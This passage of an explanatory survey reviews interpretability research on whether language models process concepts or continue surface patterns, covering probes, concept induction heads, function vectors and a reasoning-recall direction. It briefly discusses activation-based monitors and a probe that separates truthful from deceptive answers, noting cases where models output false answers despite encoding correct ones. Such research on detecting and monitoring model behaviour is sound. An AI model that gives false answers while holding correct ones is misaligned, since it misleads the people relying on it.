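# Using internal activations to tell conceptual processing from surface pattern continuation in language models

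## What is the difference between processing a concept and continuing a pattern, and how can activations be read?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train it by adjusting its internal weights until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, and it then produces answers one token at a time. This procedure doesn't determine how the network arrives at a prediction. For example, a model could complete "the opposite of hot is" with "cold" by using something that works like a concept of temperature, or by continuing a word sequence that appears thousands of times in its training text.

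Conceptual processing here means computation that depends on what a text means, so it still works when the wording, format or language changes. Surface continuation produces text from familiar word sequences, templates or recalled passages, and it fails when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. The difference matters because a correct sentence produced by surface continuation is weak evidence that the next answer will be correct. Researchers have therefore examined not only the text but also the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer and token as it processes or generates text. If those numbers distinguished the two, a system could also use them to trigger a retry, discarding a reasoning step or a whole answer and generating it again.

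Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that whether models do more than continue patterns is an empirical question about their mechanisms, because we can infer little from the training task about how a network performs it. They are answering the most deflationary view, which holds that models only continue patterns and so there is no distinction to draw. They trace this view to two comparisons. One is with the n-gram model, which predicts a word by counting how often it followed the preceding few words. The other is with a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table.

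### Correct definitions, failed applications

Output alone is a poor guide to those mechanisms. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme. It correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It supplied "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no. A person who could explain the scheme and recognize that the two words don't rhyme would be unlikely to choose "soft". The researchers named the phenomenon after Potemkin villages, which were facades with no houses behind them.

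"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" formalizes when exam questions can test understanding of a concept. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to the concept, and let an interpretation be a function f from X to {0, 1} that marks each string as a valid or invalid use. The correct interpretation is f*. The interpretations that people actually hold form a small set, because people misunderstand in regular ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku runs 5-8-5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A keystone is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation agreeing with f* on those questions must be f*. Good exam questions work as keystones for people. A model has potemkin understanding when its interpretation agrees with f* on the keystone but differs from f* elsewhere. Exams written for people also work for models if models misunderstand in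 the same ways people do, but training does not guarantee this.

Mancoridis and colleagues measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. They had seven models define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 notions from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the figures describe an earlier generation of systems. The researchers graded 94.2% of the definitions as correct. For each concept a model had defined correctly, they then asked it to classify examples as genuine or not, generate an example under constraints, and edit a passage so that it became or ceased to be an example. The average "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

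The classification figure is on a different scale from the other two. Guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to chance. The models misclassified about 27.5% of the examples. The 0.40 figures for generation and editing are plain error rates. Results also varied widely across models and subjects. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game-theory generation task for concepts they had defined, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of those on psychological biases. The study collected one generated response per model and concept, so each of these extreme results is based on about ten answers.

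Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models misread concepts consistently or inconsistently. Nine models generated true and false examples of each concept and then judged, in a separate query, whether each example qualified. On a scale where 0 is full agreement and 1 is random, the average incoherence was 0.22, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.03 and GPT-4o at 0.64. In an automated procedure, a model wrote questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded its own answers. This gave a potemkin rate of 0.62, which is double the disagreement rate of about 31%. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, 0.66 against 0.46. A model can apparently be consistent in judging its own examples but inconsistent when it answers and grades new questions.

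The study has no human baseline, so its claim that people who can define a haiku understand it rests on plausibility and hand-picked examples of odd model errors. Many students memorise definitions they cannot apply. The researchers also tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to make several correct classifications as well before being credited with the concept. Performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models have a gap between defining and applying concepts than that no human has the same gap.

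Later work found the same kind of gap elsewhere, but it varied across benchmarks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares direct questions about the mental states of characters in a story with questions that require applying the answer, such as predicting or judging behaviour. On SimpleToM, accuracy was 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points lower on the applied questions than on the direct ones; a Llama model fell from 99.4% to 27.5%. On OpenToM, the gap was only −0.8 to 8.5 points, and on a third benchmark, one model did better on the applied questions. Interventions recovered part of the lost accuracy, which suggests that some of these failures occur because the model does not use an ability it has.

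### Five working versions of the contrast

Studies of activations need a label for every input, conceptual or surface, and researchers have drawn that line in at least five ways.

The most convenient label separates reasoning from factual recall. One class contains puzzles whose answers follow from their premises, and the other contains questions that the model can only answer from stored facts. Some evidence suggests that the two draw on different parts of a network. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who measured how much small changes to a model's weights raise its prediction error, averaged over many inputs. Changing weights that many inputs share raises this average much more than changing weights that serve one memorised passage. Removing the weights with little effect on the average suppressed verbatim recitation and answering factual questions from memory,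 but left logical reasoning and answering from a supplied text largely intact. The label is imperfect because puzzles and trivia questions also differ in vocabulary, length and format.

Other studies alter a problem and record whether the model still succeeds. Syllogisms suit this test because their validity does not depend on their content. Models accept a valid argument about apples, edible fruits and fruits more readily than an equally valid one about apples, "vegetations" and institutions. But a failure after alteration does not always mean that the model lacks the concept. Models trained on "A is B" often cannot produce "B is A", but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they reverse such facts easily when the prompt contains them. The failure therefore comes from how training stored the fact rather than from an inability to handle the relation's symmetry. The paper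 also notes that newer reasoning models do much better on tasks that expose shallow processing, but that their accuracy still depends on how probable the correct output is as text.

A third version holds the meaning fixed and varies the wording, format or language. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* describes an experiment on 11 models in which reordering the multiple-choice options affected benchmark performance. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on comparable passages in 16 target languages and found an average comprehension gap of 0.078 relative to English, positive in every model. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the difference between English and Portuguese, leaves a gap of only about 0.016. *XLGoBench* (2026) tested four frontier models in seven languages on five kinds of puzzle, built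 from templates that expert raters had vetted. All four solved the simplest puzzles perfectly in every language, but their performance collapsed on the hardest. On puzzles of intermediate difficulty, all four showed gaps between languages that translation errors could not explain. Invariance is evidently a matter of degree and depends on task difficulty.

Researchers also contrast copying tokens with copying meanings. A model needs only the exact tokens to repeat a name from earlier in a text, but it has to carry over the meaning to translate a sentence. Feucht and colleagues have proposed that separate components do this copying, with token induction heads copying tokens and concept induction heads copying meanings.

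The last version concerns the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many models write before an answer. The trace may change the answer, or the model may write it after the answer is settled, and both kinds of trace can read equally well.

These versions can disagree about a single output. Suppose a user asks in Portuguese which city has the Golden Gate Bridge, and a model writes two sentences about the Californian coast and then "San Francisco". This counts as surface under the reasoning-recall version, because the model is recalling a fact. If the model gives the same answer in English, in Finnish and to a paraphrase about the orange suspension bridge, the output counts as conceptual under the invariance test. If the question is changed to ask where the bridge stood in 1900, decades before it opened, and the model still answers "San Francisco", it fails the alteration test. If deleting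 the two sentences about the coast leaves the answer unchanged, the answer did not depend on the written reasoning. The copying version does not apply, because the city's name was not in the question. A detector trained on labels from one version can therefore be correct under that version but wrong under another.

### The tools

The main language models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, use an architecture called the transformer. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running total at each token position is called the residual stream. Because layers add to the vector instead of overwriting it, information from early layers can persist to the end. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary,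 then converts the scores into probabilities.

Layers come in two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of many attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key and a value vector from each token up to that point. It multiplies the query with every key, turns the results into weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's residual stream. In "a scared, winged creature", for example, a head can add information from the two adjectives to the stream at "creature", which makes "fled" a more likely continuation than "debated". Multi-layer perceptron layers work within a single position. They combine what the heads have gathered and add associated information stored in their weights, such as the city where a bridge is located.

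A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from one of these vectors. Researchers run labelled texts through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train the probe to predict the labels while leaving the model unchanged. A linear probe computes w · x + b, where x is the activation vector and w and b are learned, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Geometrically, training looks for a flat surface that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. The choice of negative examples affects what the probe learns. A probe trained only on politicians and kitchen appliances, for example, may detect people in general rather than politicians. Because a probe can learn something other than the intended property, a careful study also reports a text baseline, which is a classifier that uses only the words, the length or the format. If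 the baseline does as well as the probe, using the activations has not improved the prediction.

An even simpler method uses the mean-difference direction, d = mean(x₁) − mean(x₂), which is the average activation over one class of inputs minus the average over the other. Projecting a new activation onto d gives a single score. This method leaves little room for overfitting, but d captures every average difference between the classes, including any difference in prompt length.

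Both methods require someone to decide beforehand what to look for, but sparse autoencoders do not. They start from the hypothesis that a model stores many more features than a layer has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, so single neurons have no clean interpretation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites x as a sum of directions from a large learned set, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, with a penalty that keeps nearly all the coefficients at or near zero. Each unit of this second network is a feature. Researchers usually name it by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong. Beckmann and Queloz list known defects: features can fail outside the data that produced them, split one concept into several, or absorb one concept into another. Heap and colleagues obtained interpretable features even from transformers with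 random weights.

Researchers can change activations as well as read them. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the activations and watch the output. Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. When they held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. Ablation removes a component or a feature. Activation patching takes activations from one run, say on a prompt about Paris, and inserts them at the same place in a run on a prompt about Rome. If the answer switches, those activations carried something the answer depended on.

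Researchers usually evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it can mislead people who want to act on the probes' outputs. For example, if 50 of 1,000 reasoning steps are faulty, a detector that catches 80% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones could well have an AUROC above 0.9. It would flag 40 faulty steps and 95 sound ones, so most retries of flagged steps would discard sound work.

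### Several mechanisms in one answer

With these tools researchers have found structures that the deflationary view does not predict, and Beckmann and Queloz sort them into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding, in their sense, when one of its features unites many descriptions of one thing, as the bridge feature does. State-of-the-world understanding requires links between features, and those links must match the state of the world. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only on move lists from the board game Othello. It produced legal moves even in a quarter of the game tree withheld from training, and its activations tracked the state of the board. A model has principled understanding when it uses a rule in place of stored cases. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around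 as on a clock face. The model first memorised the examples, then began to solve new ones after about 10,000 passes through the data. Its weights implemented addition by combining rotations on a circle.

That last case is a toy model with one task. In large models, the tiers coexist with much simpler mechanisms, an arrangement Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 runs several computations in parallel: one puts the sum near 92, another fixes the last digit as 5, and a third fixes the last two digits as 95. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the scores of sports in general, including football, while a second responds to the name and raises only basketball. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its board representation in the final moves, when simpler rules of thumb suffice. Similarly, in the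 syllogism work, researchers located a circuit that processes the logical form correctly, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it.

If this picture is right, the question of whether the model processed the concept or continued a pattern may have no single answer for a whole response, or even for one word. The word "basketball" comes partly from a loose association with sport and partly from a fact about a particular man. A yes-or-no label puts such a case in one category, and a probe trained on the label will learn whatever best predicts that assignment. Asking which mechanisms contributed to a given token, and how much each one mattered, is more defensible. It is also harder, because it requires measuring causes, which a probe by itself does not do.

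### Present in the activations, but perhaps unused

A probe is a separate classifier with its own weights, which researchers train for their own purpose. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, identifies this disconnect between the probe and the original model as a main limitation of the method. High accuracy shows that the label can be recovered from the activations at that layer, but not that any later layer uses the same direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the information may be left over from earlier processing. Such information could plausibly remain in the residual stream, where probes have found a good deal that never reaches the output. For example, *What do your logits know?* (2026) cites cases where a probe found the correct answer in a model's activations while the model was producing a false one.

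*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared language models trained on an ordinary dataset with models trained on a control dataset, where the task did not require a given linguistic property, such as verb tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. So a network can encode a property that its task gives it no reason to use, and a probe score alone would not show which model's task required it.

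The reverse also happens. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the positions of the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count there. These were vision models, so their layers need not correspond to those of a language model, but the difference between what probes can read and what the model uses does not depend on whether the input is images or text.

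A failed probe is ambiguous too, since the property may be absent or the probe may be designed to detect it in the wrong form. Li and colleagues first trained linear probes on Othello-GPT to label squares as black, white or empty, and these had high error rates. Non-linear probes brought the error down to as little as 1.7%. Nanda and colleagues then relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, and linear probes recovered the board state almost perfectly. The evidence that the model uses this representation is convincing because both teams also altered it inside the model, which then began to output moves that were legal only on the altered board.

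For language models, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies a comparable check to a probe that separates truthful from deceptive answers in a fact-checking task. It breaks the activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranks them separately by how closely they align with the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer substantially more often than ablating the same number of random features or of features that only the probe relied on. The text stayed coherent, so the flips were not a side effect of breaking the model. Many of the features the probe relied on had little effect on the model's answer.

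## Do models have separate internal routes for copying words and for carrying meanings?

When a model copies an English sentence, copying the tokens and copying the meaning usually give the same result. To find out whether different attention heads do the two jobs, researchers have therefore used tasks that allow only one of them, such as repeating random tokens or translating.

### Continuing a sequence from earlier in the text

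In this field, induction means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Suppose a prompt contains the bird name "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "ax".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how two attention layers do this. In the first, a head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the residual stream at "ax" records that "w" came before. In the second, a head at the new "w" attends to the position with that record and makes "ax" a more likely prediction. One layer would not be enough, because "ax" and the second "w" share no information until the first head has linked them. A LessWrong post, *some common confusion about induction heads*, points out that some writers use "induction head" to mean part of this two-layer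 circuit while others mean any head that behaves this way, and that the circuit may not explain the behaviour in large models.

Induction works on meaningless sequences, so it is a very pure form of surface continuation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how much models rely on it for synthetic token sequences by setting the output of every induction head to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

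### Finding heads that copy whole words

Token-by-token copying doesn't easily explain translation, because a word and its translation can have different numbers of tokens. The French for "potatoes" can take four tokens and the English two. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. They borrowed the idea from research on reading, where psychologists distinguish converting letters into sounds from accessing a word's meaning directly. One patient with a brain injury read "canary" as "parrot", which suggests that he could no longer convert letters into sounds but could still access some of the word's meaning.

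The researchers looked for these heads by activation patching. They built a prompt in two halves. The first half contained random tokens followed by a word or name such as "waxwing". The second half repeated the random tokens and then gave only "w", so a model copying from the first half should continue with "ax". A corrupted prompt had a different first half, which left nothing to copy. The researchers then took one head's output on the original prompt, at the last random token before "w", and inserted it at the same position when running the model on the corrupted prompt.

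The concept copying score is the average of P(c₂ | patched run) − P(c₂ | corrupted run) over 1,024 names and terms from a dataset of facts. Here c₂ is the second token of the word, "ax" in this example. At the patched position the model is still predicting "w", so a head that makes "ax" more likely one step later has passed on more than the next token, perhaps the whole word. The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the next token.

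Feucht and colleagues scored every head in four models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The highest-scoring heads on the two measures overlapped little, and the scores were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which its tokenizer splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane", the last token, where earlier work had found that models gather the meaning of a multi-token word. A few heads copied both tokens and concepts, including one of the highest-scoring token heads in Llama-2-7b.

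Concept heads might just copy several tokens at once, regardless of what the tokens are. To check, the researchers measured the heads' effect on the second token of random sequences. In every model, the largest effects were at most a third as large as those for real names. But the effect of any single head was tiny. The best concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, an order of magnitude more than the next head. The score is useful for ranking heads, but removing many of them together gives stronger evidence.

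### What fails when each set is removed

For the removal tests, each prompt listed ten words and then began a second list, which the model had to continue. The second list contained translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies of the words in the first. In one version, both lists contained nonsense tokens. The researchers removed a head by replacing its activations with their average over ordinary documents. They ran 1,024 prompts for each task.

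In Llama-2-7b, removing the top concept heads lowered accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect nonsense copying. Removing the top token heads destroyed nonsense copying but left the other tasks intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, as one would expect if both routes can copy them.

The two routes were less cleanly separated in the other models. Removing concept heads from OLMo-2-7b also damaged nonsense copying. Removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms, a result that Feucht and colleagues could not fully explain. They suggest that Pythia's two routes may be partly fused because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others. The separation in Llama-2-7b was also weaker for single-token words, where copying the token and copying the word are nearly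 the same operation.

With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b no longer copied a literary sentence exactly, but it kept most of the content. It dropped the aside "not without pleasure", changed "in many cases" to "many times" and moved a phrase. Llama-3-8b, asked to copy a short Python loop, wrote an equivalent one-line expression. These errors resemble that of the patient who read "canary" as "parrot".

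These are selected examples, though, and the researchers chose the setting of 32 because it produced paraphrase without completely stopping copying. Of the four models, only Llama-3-8b produced rewritten code equivalent to the original. At the same setting, Pythia-6.9b's paraphrase of the sentence added the claim that the comments were "in general, true". The loose paraphrases show that some meaning survives the loss of token heads, but they don't show that the remaining route preserves it reliably.

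### Changing the concept without the language

If concept heads carry meanings, their output should not depend on the language of the prompt. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) developed the method for testing this in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave 200 pairs of prompts to Llama 2 7B, each prompt containing five example translations followed by a word to translate. In one pair, the first prompt asked for the German word for "book" to be translated into Italian, and the second asked for the French word for "lemon" to be translated into Chinese. For each pair, they copied the residual stream at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

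Patching any of layers 0 to 11 left the answer as "lemon" in Chinese. Patching between layers 12 and 16 produced "limone", Italian for "lemon", which changed the language but not the concept. Patching later layers produced "libro", Italian for "book". The model had apparently fixed the output language at that position before the concept reached it.

To change only the concept, Dumas and colleagues instead patched at the last token of the French word, overwriting a chosen layer and every later one. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book".

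These results still allow for two explanations. The model may represent the concept separately from the language, or it may have a distinct German version of "book" and a way to turn German words into Chinese ones. If the activation for a concept C in language ℓ is a sum, z_C + z_ℓ, then averaging over several languages gives z_C plus the average of the language parts, which leaves the concept intact. If concept and language are entangled, the average should be a mixture that the model can't use well.

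Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one concept over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian prompts and patched in the result. The model translated the concept into Chinese and gave the right word a higher probability than before. Averaging over different example words while keeping the languages fixed produced no such gain, so the improvement did not come from averaging alone. The improvement also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B. When the model wrote definitions of the averaged concepts, they matched dictionary definitions about as closely as those it wrote when given the word itself, or more closely.

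This is good evidence for a shared representation of simple concepts. The researchers tested only common words such as "book" and "lemon", not concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. A shared representation may also lean towards English. Wendler and colleagues had earlier decoded the middle layers during similar tasks and found English words there before the output language appeared. The order of the steps doesn't always hold, since Fierro and colleagues found that the concept entered before the language in factual recall.

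Feucht and colleagues connected this result to their concept heads by patching the outputs of the top 80 from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. Llama-2-7b then wrote "child" in Chinese. The researchers had found these heads by copying names in English, but the heads also carried meanings between languages, which makes it much less likely that they only copy long strings.

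### Function vectors

To translate a word in a prompt, a model has to infer the task from the examples. Todd and colleagues found that a small set of attention heads carries a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. To build one, researchers run the model on many prompts with the same task, average each chosen head's output at the last token, and add the averages. Adding an antonym function vector to the activations for "fast:", with no examples in the prompt, can make the model answer "slow".

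Feucht and colleagues also patched function-vector heads between translation prompts. Patching them from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one made the model give the same word in English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads between the same prompts changed the word but kept it in Russian. However, patching function-vector heads did not switch the language between the Spanish-to-Italian and Japanese-to-Chinese prompts, and in both Llama models the top concept head was also the top function-vector head. The two roles seem distinct, even though some heads serve both.

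Other work separates following a task from repeating text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that removing function-vector heads reduced performance on tasks inferred from examples more than removing induction heads did. Removing induction heads had the larger effect on how much a model's predictions improve with a longer context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) trained models on data in which induction could not predict the correct next token. Function-vector heads and concept heads still developed, so evidently a model can form them without first learning verbatim copying.

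### The antonym example

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the function vector for a concept such as "opposite" stays the same when the wording of the task changes. They presented seven relations, including antonym, synonym, cause and effect, and translation, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They used 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, and ran all 1,050 through two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models.

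They selected heads by two criteria. For function vectors, they corrupted the examples in a prompt, turning "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" into "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then patched in head outputs from the intact prompt to see which heads restored the answer "dirty". For what they call concept vectors, they compared each head's outputs on every pair of prompts. A head scored highly if its outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. Both kinds of vector are the sum of the top heads' outputs.

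The two criteria ranked different heads highest, with no overlap between the top five on each list in any model. Longer lists overlapped more. For example, the two top-100 lists in Llama 3.1 8B shared 28 heads, compared with about ten expected by chance. For the same relation, function vectors from open questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. Function vectors still grouped by format when the model had to answer with a word instead of a letter, so letter answers alone don't explain the difference. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, but this comparison is partly circular because the researchers chose the concept heads for that property. Testing how the vectors affect new prompts is more informative.

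For that test they wrote ambiguous prompts, with three antonym pairs followed by two translations from English to French. Without steering, Llama 3.1 70B read the query "salty" as a translation task. It gave 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The researchers then added antonym vectors built from each kind of prompt. The tokens that gained the most probability were:

| Antonym prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
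|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open questions in French | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 (starts of "sucré" and "doux", French for "sweet") | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector carried the format as well as the concept. It produced French antonyms when built from French prompts, and the opening bracket of an answer such as "(a)" when built from multiple-choice prompts. The concept vector led to the same English word each time. When the prompt contained Spanish antonyms, concept vectors built from English questions favoured the Spanish antonym. They appear to strengthen "give the opposite" while the prompt determines the language. Antonyms are a favourable example, though, because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the steering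 strength and the number of heads. Across the other relations, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but their effects persisted more often when the formats differed.

Concept vectors also need the task to already be in the prompt. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the work, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025) added antonym vectors to prompts without examples. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors succeeded 58% of the time and concept vectors 2%. In the later study, patching between formats in all six combinations never identified any of the top five concept heads as a cause of the answer. The most format-independent heads are therefore not the ones that normally drive performance on these tasks. This matters for anyone who would treat those heads as a sign that the model is using a concept.

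The earlier study also found no invariant vector for "next" and "previous". The researchers looked for heads that represent these relations in the same way across days, months, letters and abstract sequences, but the best score was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for verbal relations such as antonym. Llama 3.1 70B still answered 98% of questions about familiar lists correctly. When the researchers gave it an alphabet and asked it to continue a pattern such as "abc" to "abd", its accuracy was 35% with the normal alphabet, 10% with two letters out of place and zero with ten. This drop fits surface continuation, but the researchers used only 20 prompts per alphabet, and their search for heads could have missed a nonlinear representation.

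### From separate heads to a readout

Using these heads to monitor a model would mean turning them into a measurement. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) summed the weight matrices that determine what each of the top 80 concept heads in Llama-2-7b adds to the residual stream. This gave them a single matrix that they could apply to any activation. On single-word analogies such as Athens − Greece + China, whose nearest neighbour should be Beijing, the matrix raised accuracy from 47% with raw activations to 80%. A matrix made from token heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. So the heads can separate a word's meaning from its written form, but this does not show which of the two the model will use to produce its next word.

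Some evidence comes from longer text. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) tested induction heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b on sentences that repeat an item in a list. The heads attended strongly to the item about to be repeated, especially when the wording of the two sentences matched, and showed no such attention in control sentences. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined 16 heads that attend to text far back in novels. It predicted the next token by copying whatever followed the earlier occurrence those heads attended to. One version of this rule applied at 20% of positions and was correct 47% of the time, while another applied at 10% and was correct 62% of the time. The rule is useful for prediction, but in many cases the heads attend to an earlier passage that the text does not repeat.

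A monitor that tracks only the listed heads would also miss some copying. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five individually identified induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's gain from copying. Removing any one of the other heads in the same group had almost no effect, but those heads contained redundant machinery for copying.

Even a complete list wouldn't solve the harder problem, which is that both routes run at once on ordinary text. English copying survived the removal of either set, so activity in the concept route doesn't show that the output depended on it. A monitor that reads activations would also have to outperform a simple comparison of the output with the prompt, which already reveals most verbatim copying. Induction also covers only text that is in the prompt. A model reciting a speech memorised in training is continuing a surface pattern,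 but the prompt contains no earlier version for its token induction heads to copy.

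## Can a single direction in the activations separate reasoning from recall?

A single number that showed whether a model was reasoning or recalling would make a very simple monitor. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reported such a number in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (LLaMA3, Gemma2, Mistral and OLMo2) and proposed that one direction in the residual stream moves a model between a reasoning mode and a memory mode. They called this direction a linear reasoning feature, but it is a mean-difference direction, not a sparse autoencoder feature.

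### How Hong and colleagues built the direction

MMLU-Pro is a benchmark of over 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. GPT-4o scored each question from 0 (factual recall) to 1 (multi-step reasoning). Questions above 0.5 went into the reasoning class and the rest into the recall class. The reasoning class also included GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MGSM, which contains translations of such problems into ten languages. The recall class also included PopQA, which asks for facts about named people and things, and the humanities questions from C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams.

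The researchers ran the questions through each model and recorded the residual stream, h, at the last token of the prompt. At each layer, they subtracted the mean h for recall questions from the mean h for reasoning questions to get the mean-difference direction r, then divided r by its length to get a unit vector r̂.

Suppose an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand. Two reasoning questions give (1, 3) and (2, 1), with an average of (1.5, 2). Two recall questions give (−1, −3) and (−2, −1), with an average of (−1.5, −2). Then r = (3, 4), its length is 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The reasoning questions project to 3 and 2, and the recall questions to −3 and −2. For a new question with h = (1, −2), the three operations in the study would give these results:

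| Operation | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | r̂ · h | −1, on the recall side |
| Steering with α = 0.4 | h + αr | (2.2, −0.4), which projects to +1 |
| Ablation | h − (r̂ · h)r̂ | (1.6, −1.2), which projects to 0 |

Steering shifts every question's activations by the same amount along r. Ablation sets their projection onto r to zero and leaves the components orthogonal to r unchanged.

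### Arithmetic in the labels

Hong and colleagues examined the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model from each of four families. In all eight models, reasoning questions mostly had positive values along the direction and recall questions mostly negative ones, especially in the middle layers. In three of the four families, the two versions had very similar profiles across layers, so the direction probably forms before instruction tuning.

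The projection also rose gradually with GPT-4o's scores. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures rank the questions identically, was 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B. The paper gives no figures for the other two families. Programming problems, which plausibly need both reasoning and recall, fell near the boundary between the classes.

A direction that detected calculation would correlate well with GPT-4o's scores because of the scoring instructions it was given. It was told to add 0.5 if a question contained numerical values or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, so a question with a percentage and a single calculation would start at 0.8. The instructions also described a score of 0 as covering "the inference of humanities knowledge". One worked example, a legal problem about a building owner's liability to a neighbour, got 0.35,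 even though the accompanying analysis described it as requiring multi-step reasoning. A model that worked carefully through the law would therefore still count as recalling.

Hong and colleagues argued against this kind of explanation, pointing out that the same direction separated the classes across answer formats, subjects and languages. But all six question sets contributed to the averages that define the direction, so none of them tests it on a new source. The comparison across languages is also weaker than it looks, because it sets translated maths problems against Chinese humanities questions, and a word problem in Swahili still contains quantities to add up. The study has no text baseline, so we don't know how well the words or the length of a question would have separated the same classes.

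### Steering in both directions

Steering is a better test of whether the model uses the direction. Hong and colleagues added αr to the activations at every token of the question, at one layer. They used positive α for the reasoning sets and negative α for the recall sets, and chose the size of α on separate validation questions. The table gives the base models' accuracy in percent before and after steering.

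| Question set | LLaMA3-8B | Gemma2-9B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
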